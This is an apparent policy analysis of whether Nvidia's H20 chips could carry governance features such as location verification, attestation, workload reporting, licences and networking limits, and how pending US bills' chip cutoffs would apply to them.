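For Nvidia's most powerful chips, detecting diversion is often enough. BIS presumptively denies licences to export the B300 to China, so a B300 found in Shenzhen was almost certainly smuggled, whatever it is running. But an H20 that ByteDance bought under a US licence is in China lawfully, so a location check would only confirm that it is where it is expected to be.

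Buyers can still divert H20s. A Chinese buyer could send them to Russia, for instance, or a company in Singapore could send them to China. But most H20s were originally sold to China, which is where an overseer would look for smuggled chips.

### Location verification

Satellite navigation is a poor way to check where a chip is. The signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and faking them can cost as little as $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It recommends timing messages to and from the chip instead. A later document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the process in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

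1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. A GPU cannot run the whole exchange itself, so the host computer's main processor passes on the signed reply.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time. It repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion on the network only adds delay.
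4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all their circles.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

$$\text{maximum distance} = \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{2} \times 200 \text{ km per millisecond}.$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark by fibre. Suppose Nvidia sold chips to a data centre in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

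A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location. The owner can easily add delay to make the chip look farther away than it is, but making it look nearer is hard because signals cannot travel faster than light. A chip that answers after 60 milliseconds could be in Beijing, or in Singapore on a bad connection. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. An overseer could treat slow or missing replies as a reason to investigate.

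Landmarks can give a tighter estimate if they first measure typical delays among themselves. Academic tests in Europe and the United States achieved a precision of about 100 km this way. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. These tighter estimates are less secure, because an owner with an unusually fast private connection can respond in less than the typical delay.

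The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied it, a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The key is part of the processor and hard to extract, but Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, they correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs.

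The H20 could probably support location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, which use the same silicon as the H20. The demonstration used rented Google servers as landmarks.

However, a location check would provide little information about an H20 already in China. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 3,250 square kilometres, enough to hold all the data centres in a large city. If checks placed 2,700 H20s in one such circle, BIS would have a reason to look for a supercomputer, but the chips could equally be in ten different buildings. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet, so H20s in Malaysia would pass even if their owner rented them all to a Chinese developer.

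Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told Mulligan that location verification would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". He meant to reassure customers, but this is also the method's main limitation for anyone who wants to govern how the chips are used.

### Attestation

Attestation also relies on a key inside the chip, but it checks the chip's identity and firmware rather than its location. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. A program on the host computer requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings from the GPU. The GPU signs them, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats the check daily or on demand.

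Passing an attestation check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. Other governance features depend on this, since a usage counter or a licence check is unreliable if the owner can replace the firmware it relies on. But a chip runs the same firmware whether it is answering customers or generating rollouts for training, so firmware attestation alone does not control how the chip is used.

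The H20 has the hardware for attestation. Nvidia built a root of trust, the component that attestation signatures rely on, into its Hopper chips. Nvidia's release notes (2025) list the H20 among the chips that can run in confidential-computing mode, which includes attestation and protects a customer's work from the operator of the machine.

On Hopper chips, each protected virtual machine in this mode can use only one GPU, and the GPUs cannot exchange data directly, so this mode cannot run DeepSeek's large models. Nvidia offers another mode for groups of eight Hopper GPUs, but its announcement names only H100 and H200 systems.

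Fleet Intelligence does not use the H20's attestation hardware. According to Nvidia's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, the service runs on Hopper GPUs "without attestation" and offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. Judging by the demonstration on H100s, Nvidia could probably add signed location checks to the H20 by changing only software.

### What Nvidia already offers

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service, in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. It collects data on power, temperature, memory bandwidth and how busy each GPU is. It also uses communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software only reads data, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's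 *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, whereas Nvidia made perhaps a million H20s in 2024 alone. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

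The requirement is unlikely to affect many H20s. Most belong to large Chinese companies that bought them before the requirement existed, and Nvidia has little leverage over these owners because it has stopped selling AI chips to China. An H20 that did run the software would report its location without a signed proof of its identity, so the overseer would have to trust a program on the owner's computer. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, which requires no feature on the chip.

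Nvidia has reportedly acknowledged in private that tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

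Foster has an interest in the bill, but the evidence supports his account. Nvidia already sells chips with a tool that estimates location, and the method has worked on H100s. The bill would also accept inspections or statements from companies instead of an electronic check. Foster's account covers only tracking, so it isn't evidence that Nvidia could easily show what a chip is running.

### Workload reporting

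Workload reporting comes closer to governing how a chip is used. The chip counts what it does, such as arithmetic operations and bytes read from memory, and signs the totals. An overseer adds up the reports from many chips.

The H100 already has many of the necessary counters. Ansari lists counters for operations, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe (the connection to the host computer). But these counters exist for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, so they are weak evidence if the owner wants to hide something.

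Ansari describes two more secure designs. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. Neither is ready to use. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into service.

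Nobody can add circuits to an existing H20. In *Part II*, a technical report on designs for governance features, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest adding parts to the server instead, for example by replacing its network card with one that also checks the chip's work. They think this could be especially important in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. However, an owner can disconnect an added part more easily than a built-in one.

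#### Recognising training

Good counters should be able to distinguish training from decode, though an H20 needs more of them than an H100. When decoding 64 streams with the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, an H100 would use at most 22% of its peak computing speed, so low utilization would suggest inference. An H20 would reach its computing limit on the same task, as it might during training, so high utilization would not distinguish the two.

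Memory traffic would still distinguish training from decode. When decoding 64 streams, the H20 reads weights at about 2.3 TB per second. If it processed 4,096 tokens each time it read the weights, as it might in training, the rate would fall to about 0.04 TB per second. Training moves other data too, but its ratio of operations to bytes should remain much higher than in decode.

Ansari reports that classifiers tested on real data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth. However, the operators were cooperating, and Ansari found no systematic test of such classifiers against someone who disguises a workload. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud companies.

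Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs on a company's H20s are training and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the other jobs. An overseer could use these flags to choose what to inspect, but not as proof of a violation.

### Telling rollouts from ordinary serving

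Rollouts are a harder case, because a chip that generates them does much the same work as one that answers customers. Both are mostly decode. The 95% figure comes from separating training from other computing, so it does not show that a classifier could separate two kinds of decode. Reinforcement learning does have some distinctive patterns:

| Sign | Rollouts | Ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | after each iteration | when the operator changes or restarts a model |
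| Prompts | many attempts at the same problem | mostly different requests |
| Load on the chips | falls as the last long attempts finish, then jumps | follows customer demand |
| Outputs | stored, scored and sent to training chips | sent to customers, sometimes also logged |

The weight updates look easiest to detect. For a 72-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, each update is 72 GB. A server with eight H20s that generates 5,700 tokens per second produces about 14 megabytes of text in ten minutes, assuming four bytes per token. One weight update is therefore about 5,000 times as large as ten minutes of answers, and a traffic counter could detect it without reading the content.

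Such traffic can be innocent, since a cloud company also loads weights when it switches models or starts extra copies. A developer could also make the updates less conspicuous by sending only the changes. Sending them less often can slow learning, because rollouts would then come from outdated weights.

The other signs are weaker. Repeated prompts and scored outputs also occur when a service tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Scoring often happens on other computers, where a feature on the H20 cannot detect it. Newer training systems start fresh rollouts before the old batch is finished, which smooths out the load.

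These patterns follow from how published training systems work, but that is only indirect evidence that an overseer could detect them. Detection would be harder in a data centre whose operator mixes rollouts with customer requests and tries to conceal the difference, and Ansari's figures do not cover that situation.

An operator could instead prove that its chips are doing ordinary serving. Petrie and Aarne describe trusted computing environments that give hard-to-fake evidence of what software is running, and say two companies are using them to record how a model was trained. An operator could similarly attest that its serving software loads only weights with a registered digital fingerprint. Reinforcement learning changes the weights after every iteration, so the updated models would fail the check.

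This approach has gaps too. The developer could save answers from the registered model and train a different model on them. On the H20, the approach also can't be used for the largest models, because each protected virtual machine is limited to one GPU.

If the weight updates run on H100s, reports from those chips could cover every rollout that affects the model, so an overseer may not need to recognise rollouts on the H20s.

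### Renewable licences

With a renewable licence, a chip works only for a fixed period or a fixed number of operations. Before the licence runs out, the chip sends the issuer a request with its identity and a random number. The issuer signs a new licence for that request, and the chip checks the signature before it continues. If the issuer refuses, the chip slows down or stops.

Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware might be enough to add a licence check to existing chips. Many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which would make the check hard to remove, though not impossible for someone with physical access. Nvidia would have to write the new firmware, and owners would have to install it. A Chinese company has little reason to install an update that would let an American issuer switch off its H20s, so licences would probably apply only to new chips.

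The licence terms would also have to suit an inference chip. An H20 running the 70-billion-parameter model for one user performs about 8 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 296 trillion at 8 bits. At that rate, a licence for the number of operations the chip could perform in one month at peak speed would last about three years. Serving more users at once would use it up faster, but a licence that expired after a set period would be simpler and harder to make last longer than intended.

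The issuer of a chip's licence can govern how the chip is used by renewing the licence only after receiving satisfactory workload reports, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, or after an inspection. The reports or inspection are needed because the licence itself does not show what the chip is running. Conditional renewal could matter for H20s sold lawfully to China, because the issuer could respond to misuse after the sale, which a location check would not allow.

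A feature that can stop a chip also needs better protection against tampering than one that only reports. For reporting, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering leaves visible traces, because an owner who fears discovery will not try it. But inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres to find the traces. A limit on future use also has to work against an owner who does not mind getting caught, so the protective enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in.

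Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. The Chip Security Act would not go that far, since its text, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, states that it does not require a "kill switch".

### Networking limits

O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting how many chips can work together by encrypting the connections between them, so that each chip can communicate only with approved chips. An overseer could then verify or cap the size of a cluster. Hopper chips do not yet support this. Nvidia's protected mode for eight GPUs leaves the traffic between them unencrypted.

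In 2023, BIS gave the example of a group of up to 256 chips that can exchange only 1 GB per second with anything outside the group. This limit would make a large pre-training run very slow. Suppose a developer trains a 72-billion-parameter model on 10,000 H20s, in about 40 such groups, and processes 4 million tokens per update. At 40% of peak speed, each group finishes its arithmetic for an update in about 3 seconds and then has to share its results with the other groups. At 16 bits per weight, the results come to 144 GB and take at least 144 seconds to send, so the chips would be idle about 98% of the time. Training methods that exchange results less often would reduce the delay, and Ansari counts them among the main threats to this kind of governance.

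The limit would barely slow inference and would delay rollouts only modestly. Sending 72 GB of new weights to a group at 1 GB per second would take 72 seconds. Zhong and colleagues needed less than 2% of an iteration for the same transfer over a link ten times as fast, so at this speed it would take less than 20%. Developers could avoid much of that delay by generating rollouts while the weights arrive. A smaller project could do all its reinforcement learning within one group, since ByteDance reported using only 128 H20s.

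A tighter cap would interfere with some of this work, but a cap of eight chips would still let a single server run DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On an H20, a networking limit would therefore mainly prevent large-scale pre-training, the frontier task for which the chip is least suited.

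## Where a cutoff would have to be drawn

Two bills in the US Congress come close to requiring governance features on chips like the H20, but neither clearly does. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for exported AI chips, but it defines those chips mainly by ECCN 3A090, the entry that leaves out the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act has a bandwidth criterion that includes the H20, but it would require export licences, not features on the chip.

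Both bills may soon become law. Congressional leaders have agreed to include them in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, an annual defence law that Congress has passed for more than half a century, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The leaders still needed the consent of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported his support on 3 December. A day later, the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) that the bills had changed only slightly and that people familiar with the talks expected the final package that week. Congress still has to pass the package.

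Each bill exists in several versions. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House defence bill, and Mast (2026) proposed adding the AI OVERWATCH Act, in separate amendments both titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House had passed its defence bill by October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version. The final wording may differ from the June amendments, particularly in the definitions.

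### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports to a foreign country or transfers within one. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names. Huizenga's text permits four kinds:

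- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The audits and attestations need no feature on the chip, so Commerce could implement the whole act without changing any chips. Rehman (2026) also argues, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the inspection date can move chips back for the day. This reading of the text is correct, although Rehman has no legal training.

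The act states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. These clauses do not prohibit the department from taking any of these steps, and another clause preserves all of Commerce's existing export-control powers.

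Chips already abroad would be affected only if someone moved them to another country or transferred them to a new owner or use. The million or so H20s in China could stay there without any governance mechanism.

The timetable allows for stronger features later. Commerce would report its preferred mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, it would assess possible improvements, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use". It could require these improvements up to two years after each assessment. Rehman thinks such deadlines are far too long given the pace of AI, although Commerce could move faster.

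Commerce would also have wide discretion to require less. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules.

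### Does the Chip Security Act cover the H20?

The bill's definition covers products in ECCN 3A090, in 4A090 (computers that contain such chips) and in several related entries, plus "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The H20 falls outside 3A090, so the bill covers it only if it counts as one of those other items. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described a much broader scope, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal.

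There is a good case that the H20 should carry governance features. It uses the same silicon as the H100 and runs the same software. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, only 1.3% below the 2,400 cutoff, and nobody could notice that difference by using the chip.

But the same reasoning would apply to every chip slightly below a cutoff, so the cutoffs would mean very little. The AI OVERWATCH Act gives another reason for doubt, because it uses nearly the same phrase and then adds a separate bandwidth criterion. If "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" already covered chips like the H20, that criterion would be largely unnecessary. A court would probably notice that the two bills, which might be enacted in the same law, differ on this point.

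In practice, Commerce would decide which reading applies. The bill adopts a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so either reading would be hard for a chipmaker to challenge. Commerce must also keep adjusting the definition, but only to ensure it covers nothing except data-centre products. It could use that power to remove chips from the list, but using it to add the H20 would be hard to justify.

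BIS could settle the matter without Congress by adding a bandwidth criterion to 3A090. The Chip Security Act refers to that entry without tying it to the text in force on a particular date, so the act's coverage would presumably change with the entry. BIS could also shrink the act's coverage by raising the cutoffs.

The mechanisms also only have to detect *illegal* diversion. The H20 needs a licence for China because of a letter that BIS sent to Nvidia in April 2025, and such a letter binds the company that receives it. An independent dealer in Malaysia who never received one might be able to resell H20s to China lawfully, so a location check that found those chips in Shenzhen might not reveal a violation.

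### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would require

The AI OVERWATCH Act would close that gap, because its licence requirement applies to whoever exports the chip. A seller would need a licence to send a covered chip to any company located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or with a parent company there. Mast's text covers the chips in 3A090 and 4A090, similar products, and any data-centre chip that meets one of these conditions:

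- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two combined

The H20 easily meets the last condition, with 4,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The three bandwidth figures match those reported from the April 2025 letter. They also appeared in the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill by Senator Jim Banks that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. That bill passed the Senate in 2025, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), but did not make it into that year's defence law. Neither that bill nor its successor required any feature on the chip.

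The new act would treat the H20 more strictly than the current arrangement does. It would cancel all existing licences for covered chips going to these countries. Commerce would have to reject every new application until two weeks after it gave Congress a national AI strategy, and Mast's text sets no deadline for that strategy. Once that period ended, Commerce could approve a sale only if it had sent Congress the details at least 30 days earlier.

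One certification in that notice comes close to requiring a governance feature. Commerce would have to certify that the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. The notice does not specify these mechanisms. A location check could not provide this assurance, and neither could a workload report, because a chip that analyses intercepted messages does much the same work as one that summarises business emails. Commerce would more likely rely on contracts and inspections.

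Even this provision may be dropped. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the version in the Senate defence bill instead has Commerce certify that exports will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing end-use controls or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The summary gives no technical cutoffs, so it is unclear whether that version kept the bandwidth criterion. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, had the same chip definitions as Mast's text.

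#### The stricter class leaves out bandwidth

The act would also require Commerce to refuse every licence to these countries for "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the lower TPP and density cutoffs in the list above apply instead. Mast's text has no end date for the ban. The Senate version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

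None of these conditions covers memory bandwidth. The BIS rule of January 2026 also uses the 21,000 figure, but pairs it with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB per second. If Nvidia launched a new H20 in 2027 with the same TPP and three times the memory bandwidth, it would need a licence but would not be restricted. A new chip with the H200's computing power would be restricted, even if its memory were much slower.

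Trusted American companies could send covered chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, under an exemption that is also based on computing power. To qualify, a company must keep at least half of its combined TPP in the United States. An H20 adds only 15% as much to that total as an H100, so a company could place most of its memory bandwidth abroad and still comply.

### Testing the cutoffs on hard cases

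A requirement for governance features could use either bill's definition or a different one. The next table applies three possible definitions to six chips. The first uses the TPP and density cutoffs in 3A090. The second adds the AI OVERWATCH Act's bandwidth criterion to those cutoffs. The third instead adds a cutoff for bandwidth relative to computing power, so that it also covers chips with a ridge point below 100 operations per byte at 16 bits.

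| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ridge point | TPP and density | With bandwidth | With ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 37 | no | yes | yes |
| H20 with slower memory and an interconnect of 300 GB/s (imaginary) | 2,368 | 1,398 | 106 | no | no | no |
| Nvidia L4 | about 1,940 | 300 | about 400 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nvidia P100 | about 340 | 732 | 29 | no | no | yes |
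| NEC vector processor | about 310 | 2,450 | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| First Groq LPU | 6,000 | no DRAM | none | yes | yes | yes |

#### TPP alone

The TPP and density cutoffs miss the H20 but cover the L4, a small data-centre card for video processing and light inference. The L4's small chip gives it a density of about 6.6, which puts it in the stricter tier of 3A090, even though its memory is only a thirteenth as fast as the H20's. If the aim is to cover chips that can run or help train frontier models, the cutoffs should cover the H20 rather than the L4.

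Lowering the TPP cutoff would not help for long. If lawmakers reduced it to 2,000, Nvidia could get under it by slowing the H20's arithmetic by 16% without changing its memory. With the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, the slower chip would still generate 57 tokens per second for a single user, though it would reach its computing limit at 31 streams instead of 37.

The main advantage of TPP is that it is simple and reliably covers the chips that do pre-training and weight updates. A lawmaker who cares only about those uses has little reason to add anything else.

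#### TPP or bandwidth

If a bandwidth criterion is added, the H20 exceeds it by a wide margin. To bring the chip under the threshold, Nvidia would have to cut its memory bandwidth by 65%, to just under 1,400 GB per second, which would slow decode for a single user from 57 tokens per second to 20. It would also have to cut the interconnect bandwidth from about 1,030 GB per second to about 300, to stay below the limit of 1,700 on the two combined.

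Manufacturers would still build chips just below the cutoff, as Nvidia apparently did with the RTX Pro 6000D. Its reported memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second is 0.1% below the memory cutoff. Its ordinary PCIe connection adds about 128 GB per second, bringing the combined total to roughly 1,530, which is also below the limit of 1,700. A bandwidth criterion with these limits would therefore miss the chip, which would be covered only if its computing power or density were high enough.

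Several such chips could replace one H20. Three chips with 1,333 GB per second each together match an H20's memory bandwidth and can have nearly three times its computing power without any of them reaching the TPP cutoff. The performance density criterion prevents this workaround for computing power, but the bandwidth criterion has no equivalent. The combined limit provides some protection, because each of the three chips could exchange at most about 366 GB per second with others, compared with the H20's 900. This would matter most for large mixture-of-experts models, which have to be spread over many chips, and much less for rollouts with a small model that fits on one chip.

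The criterion can also cover chips that have little to do with frontier AI. NEC's vector processor, designed for scientific work such as weather simulation, has 2,450 GB per second of memory bandwidth but a TPP of only about 310. An exclusion for ordinary microprocessors might exempt it, but the wording is vague. Both bills also exclude chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. That exempts gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, whose memory runs at 1,792 GB per second, even if a buyer fills a data centre with them.

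Such errors would become more common as memory improves. Memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of about 1.6 every two years, so a chip line now at half the cutoff would pass it in about three years. Under Mast's text, Commerce could not change the figures until two years after submitting its AI strategy, and would then need an interagency committee's approval.

##### Chips with little or no DRAM

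Chips that keep the model in SRAM are an obvious gap in a cutoff based on DRAM bandwidth. Groq's first LPU had no DRAM at all and read its 230 megabytes of SRAM at 80 TB per second, 20 times the H20's memory bandwidth. But Groq listed its speed as 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

$$750 \times 8 = 6{,}000.$$

TPP alone therefore covers it. The newer Groq 3 LPU is unlikely to be slower.

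A manufacturer could get round this by slowing the arithmetic. With a TPP of 2,300 and the same die of about 725 square millimetres, the first LPU would have a density just below 3.2. None of the three definitions would cover it, yet it could still read its memory just as fast. But holding the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would take more than 300 of these chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 4 bits would need about 1,600 chips even with the Groq 3's larger memory, while a buyer could run it on eight of the later H20s.

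Counting SRAM bandwidth would cover too many chips, because ordinary processors also have fast SRAM caches. A cutoff for the amount of SRAM on a chip would be more selective. For now the gap is mostly theoretical, since anyone evading the rule with SRAM-based chips would need hundreds of them for one model.

##### Large but slower memory

Qualcomm's AI200, an accelerator for inference, poses the opposite problem. Each card has 768 GB of memory, as much as eight H20s combined. The memory is LPDDR, a type common in phones that is cheaper and slower than HBM. Qualcomm's announcement in October 2025 gave neither a TPP nor a standard bandwidth figure, so it is unclear how the cutoffs would affect the card. If the card contains several processors, the cutoffs might also apply to each one separately.

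Suppose a card's total memory bandwidth is just below 1,400 GB per second. It could hold DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at 8 bits per parameter. For a single user, it would read only the 37 billion parameters active for each token and could generate up to 38 tokens per second. With 200 streams, it would need to read nearly all the experts at every step, which it could do only about twice a second. That gives roughly 400 tokens per second in total but only two per stream, so a 10,000-token rollout would take about 80 minutes.

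Such a card would be too slow for most customers and for long rollouts, but one person or a few agents could run a large model on it. A bandwidth cutoff would miss this use. A memory capacity cutoff could catch it, but would also cover many ordinary servers.

Mast's text also leaves "total DRAM bandwidth" and "interconnect bandwidth" undefined, although it defines TPP and density. This could matter for Qualcomm's planned AI250, which does some of its computing next to the memory. Qualcomm says it will have more than ten times the "effective" bandwidth. A manufacturer could argue that data that never travels to the main processor should not count toward the bandwidth total. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by adopting BIS's January 2026 definition and adding a rule for computing inside or beside the memory.

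#### Bandwidth relative to computing power

The ratio of compute to memory bandwidth, called the ridge point, matches the definition of an inference-oriented accelerator most closely, but it makes a poor cutoff because a chip can be well balanced for decode and still add almost no inference capacity. Nvidia's P100, introduced in 2016, has a lower ridge point than the H20, so a cutoff that covered the H20 would also cover the P100, which has less than a fifth of the H20's memory bandwidth.

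The ratio also adds nothing useful to an ordinary bandwidth criterion. A chip just under the TPP cutoff of 2,400 runs at just under 150 teraflops at 16 bits. To escape a ratio cutoff of 100 operations per byte, its memory bandwidth can be at most

$$150 \div 100 = 1.5 \text{ TB per second}.$$

A slower chip must have even less. Leaving aside unusually large packages, which can have a higher TPP at low density, the ratio therefore covers every chip that an absolute cutoff of 1,500 GB per second would. It adds only chips with slower memory, such as the P100. Lawmakers could exempt these by setting a minimum bandwidth, but then they might as well use bandwidth alone.

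#### Total computing in a cluster

A cutoff could instead depend on how much computing power an owner has in one place. This fits O'Gara and colleagues' argument that governance should focus on the few developers of frontier AI. Such a cutoff would also exempt a university with 50 H20s, which any chip-level definition that covers the H20 would include.

The existing US rule on supercomputers applies to systems that reach 200 petaflops at 32 bits, or 100 at 64 bits, in a space that would hold about 400 racks. The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold, but it assumes a 32-bit format with reduced precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the chip reaches 44 teraflops, so it would take about 4,500. The H20 is much slower at 64 bits, and reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 chips.

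The institute also claimed that Tencent had very likely breached this rule by installing H20s in a facility where it trained a large model. The claim is plausible, but the public evidence does not prove it. Training a model the size of Hunyuan-Large would take 2,700 H20s about 250 days at 40% of their peak speed, and 4,500 about 150 days. A company in a competitive market would probably want to finish sooner, which would require more chips. But Tencent's code links H20s only to fine-tuning, so the company may have done the main training on other chips. A breach would also depend on what the exporter or whoever transferred the chips knew about their intended use.

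Outsiders cannot tell how many H20s Tencent connected or what the chips were used for, which is an argument for governance features. But this uncertainty also shows why a cluster cutoff is hard to use in deciding which chips should carry the features. Nvidia has to build or install them before the sale, when it may not know where a chip will end up. A buyer could order 1,000 chips at a time through different subsidiaries and connect them later. An overseer could find out which clusters exceeded the limit only if all the chips had the features.

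Like TPP, a limit based on computing power is lenient on H20s. In the format the institute used, 200 petaflops corresponds to about 2,700 H20s or 400 H100s, but the H20s have eight times the total memory bandwidth. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need 1,700 to 2,700 H20s, so an operator could run a project the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort without reaching the limit. ByteDance's reinforcement learning on 128 H20s would be far below it.

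Operators can also spread their chips out. This would seriously hamper pre-training, but when Zhong and colleagues separated rollouts from weight updates, sending weights between data centres took less than 2% of each iteration. Agents working on separate problems hardly need to communicate. A company could therefore stay under the limit by keeping several clusters of 2,500 H20s in different buildings and using them together, while another company with 5,000 in one hall would exceed it even if it used them only to answer customers' questions.

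## What the requirement would cost and who would accept it

China's government objected to governance features on the H20 before the United States had required any. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to track or control it. If proposals alone could provoke this, Nvidia might lose customers under an actual requirement, possibly to its Chinese competitor Huawei.

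### The accusation of backdoors

The regulator said it summoned Nvidia because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown (TRT World, 2025). It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, so this one did not in itself ban purchases of the chip. But CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that it came only about two weeks after the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

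Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a remote way to access or control them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against the American proposals in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

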